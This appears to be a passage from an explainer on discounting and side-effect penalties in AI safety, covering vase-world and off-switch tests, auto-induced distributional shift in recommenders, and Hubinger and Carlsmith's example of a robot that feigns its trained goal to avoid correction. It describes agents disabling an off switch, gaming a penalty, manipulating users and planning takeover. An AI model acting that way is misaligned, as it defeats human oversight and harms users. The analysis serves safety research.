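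In the vase world, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. When the comparison state was the result of inaction since the start, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Comparing with stepwise inaction instead removed this incentive, because it penalised the rescue only once. The agent also left the vase safe when the penalty counted only permanent losses of options, because the rescue was reversible.

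Another test included an off switch that the agent could disable. A relative-reachability penalty for losing options, compared with doing nothing since the start, let the agent disable the switch. Penalizing gains as well as losses prevented this but could also discourage useful changes.

Stepwise inaction is a poor comparison when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison, so the agent gets no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better null action, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task. They also mention Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, in which inaction means that nobody ever deployed the agent, so the car would not be on the road.

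The best defence of idleness is that an agent that never acts does no more damage than one that was never deployed, provided people keep whatever protected them before. A grid company loses little from an idle agent if it keeps its human operators, but if it has dismissed them, it may get a blackout that would not have happened without the agent. Where people depend on an agent, the designer can choose a null action that hands control to a person, or brings a car to a safe stop, instead of one that leaves the controls untouched.

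### A low γ in training and a far-sighted result

In practice, γ is a setting in a training procedure, and the trained system may not discount future rewards at that rate, although all these calculations assume it does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
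|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step, so an agent that maximises its discounted reward should cooperate only if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, and a simple learning algorithm almost always learned to defect, as intended.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but many of the agents now learned to cooperate. When the outer loop compared scores, an agent that had happened to cooperate was benefiting from its own earlier cooperation, so the loop copied it. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

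Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. When a learner usually repeats its last action, most of its cooperative actions follow earlier cooperative ones, so it can credit the present action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Cooperating with oneself is harmless, but it means giving up reward now for more later, which γ = 0 was supposed to prevent. In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop improved accuracy and also made users' interests shift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. A company that trains a recommender with γ = 0, then keeps whichever version retains the most users after three months, has in effect added its own outer loop.

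Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. Context swapping brought cooperation in the game down to near its original level, though it still reached 20% in some small populations, and it did not work in the recommender simulation. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) lists shorter horizons as one way to limit manipulation, but warns that agents may still learn to influence users.

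A system's goals may also differ from its training reward. Carlsmith points out that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the system acquires. One example, from earlier work by Hubinger and co-authors, is a robot whose developers train it to go to A, although its own goal is to reach B. It has two training episodes and three more after training ends. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the three later ones. This can happen even with a γ of 0 in training, because the robot earns the full reward in each training episode and its motive for doing so lies outside the reward.

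Developers rely on short training to produce long-term concerns. Carlsmith notes that they may train a model to be harmless using rewards for short conversations, yet hope it will care about a bomb that goes off in ten years.

In 2023, Carlsmith knew of no AI system that had developed such a scheme naturally, and thought it reasonable to expect that training on short episodes would often produce goals close to the reward for the episode. Carlsmith also thinks that training for long-term goals makes such schemes more likely, so a short horizon may help but doesn't guarantee safety. Later experiments by Farquhar and colleagues support this reply, since one-step training prevented multi-step cheating in their three tasks. But the experiments measured behaviour on the training tasks and didn't test what the systems would do with an opportunity that appeared only after training.

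### Which tasks make an agent useless, and which make it dangerous

Heavy discounting is most likely to make an agent useless when success takes many steps and idling does little damage, as in research or a long software project. Discounting then puts what Ma and colleagues call a length tax on every extra turn, and the agent usually leaves the work visibly unfinished.

The danger is greater when an agent can finish its work quickly and the damage comes later or falls on other people. Examples include disposing of chemicals, answering requests for dangerous information and recommending news. A shortsighted agent can do very well at these tasks by its own measure, so a high score doesn't show that the agent is safe. Access to other people's computers increases the danger because it lets the agent do more within a few steps.

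In maintenance and care, an agent that fails to act can be both useless and dangerous. One that ignores the crack in the dam endangers everyone downstream, and one that looks after a patient can do similar harm by never calling a doctor. Raising γ above 0.912 makes the agent seal the crack, and keeping it below 0.966 still deters a 20-step takeover in which the agent gives up all its ordinary reward. If the agent becomes able to take over in seven steps, no value of γ will both make it seal the crack and deter the takeover.
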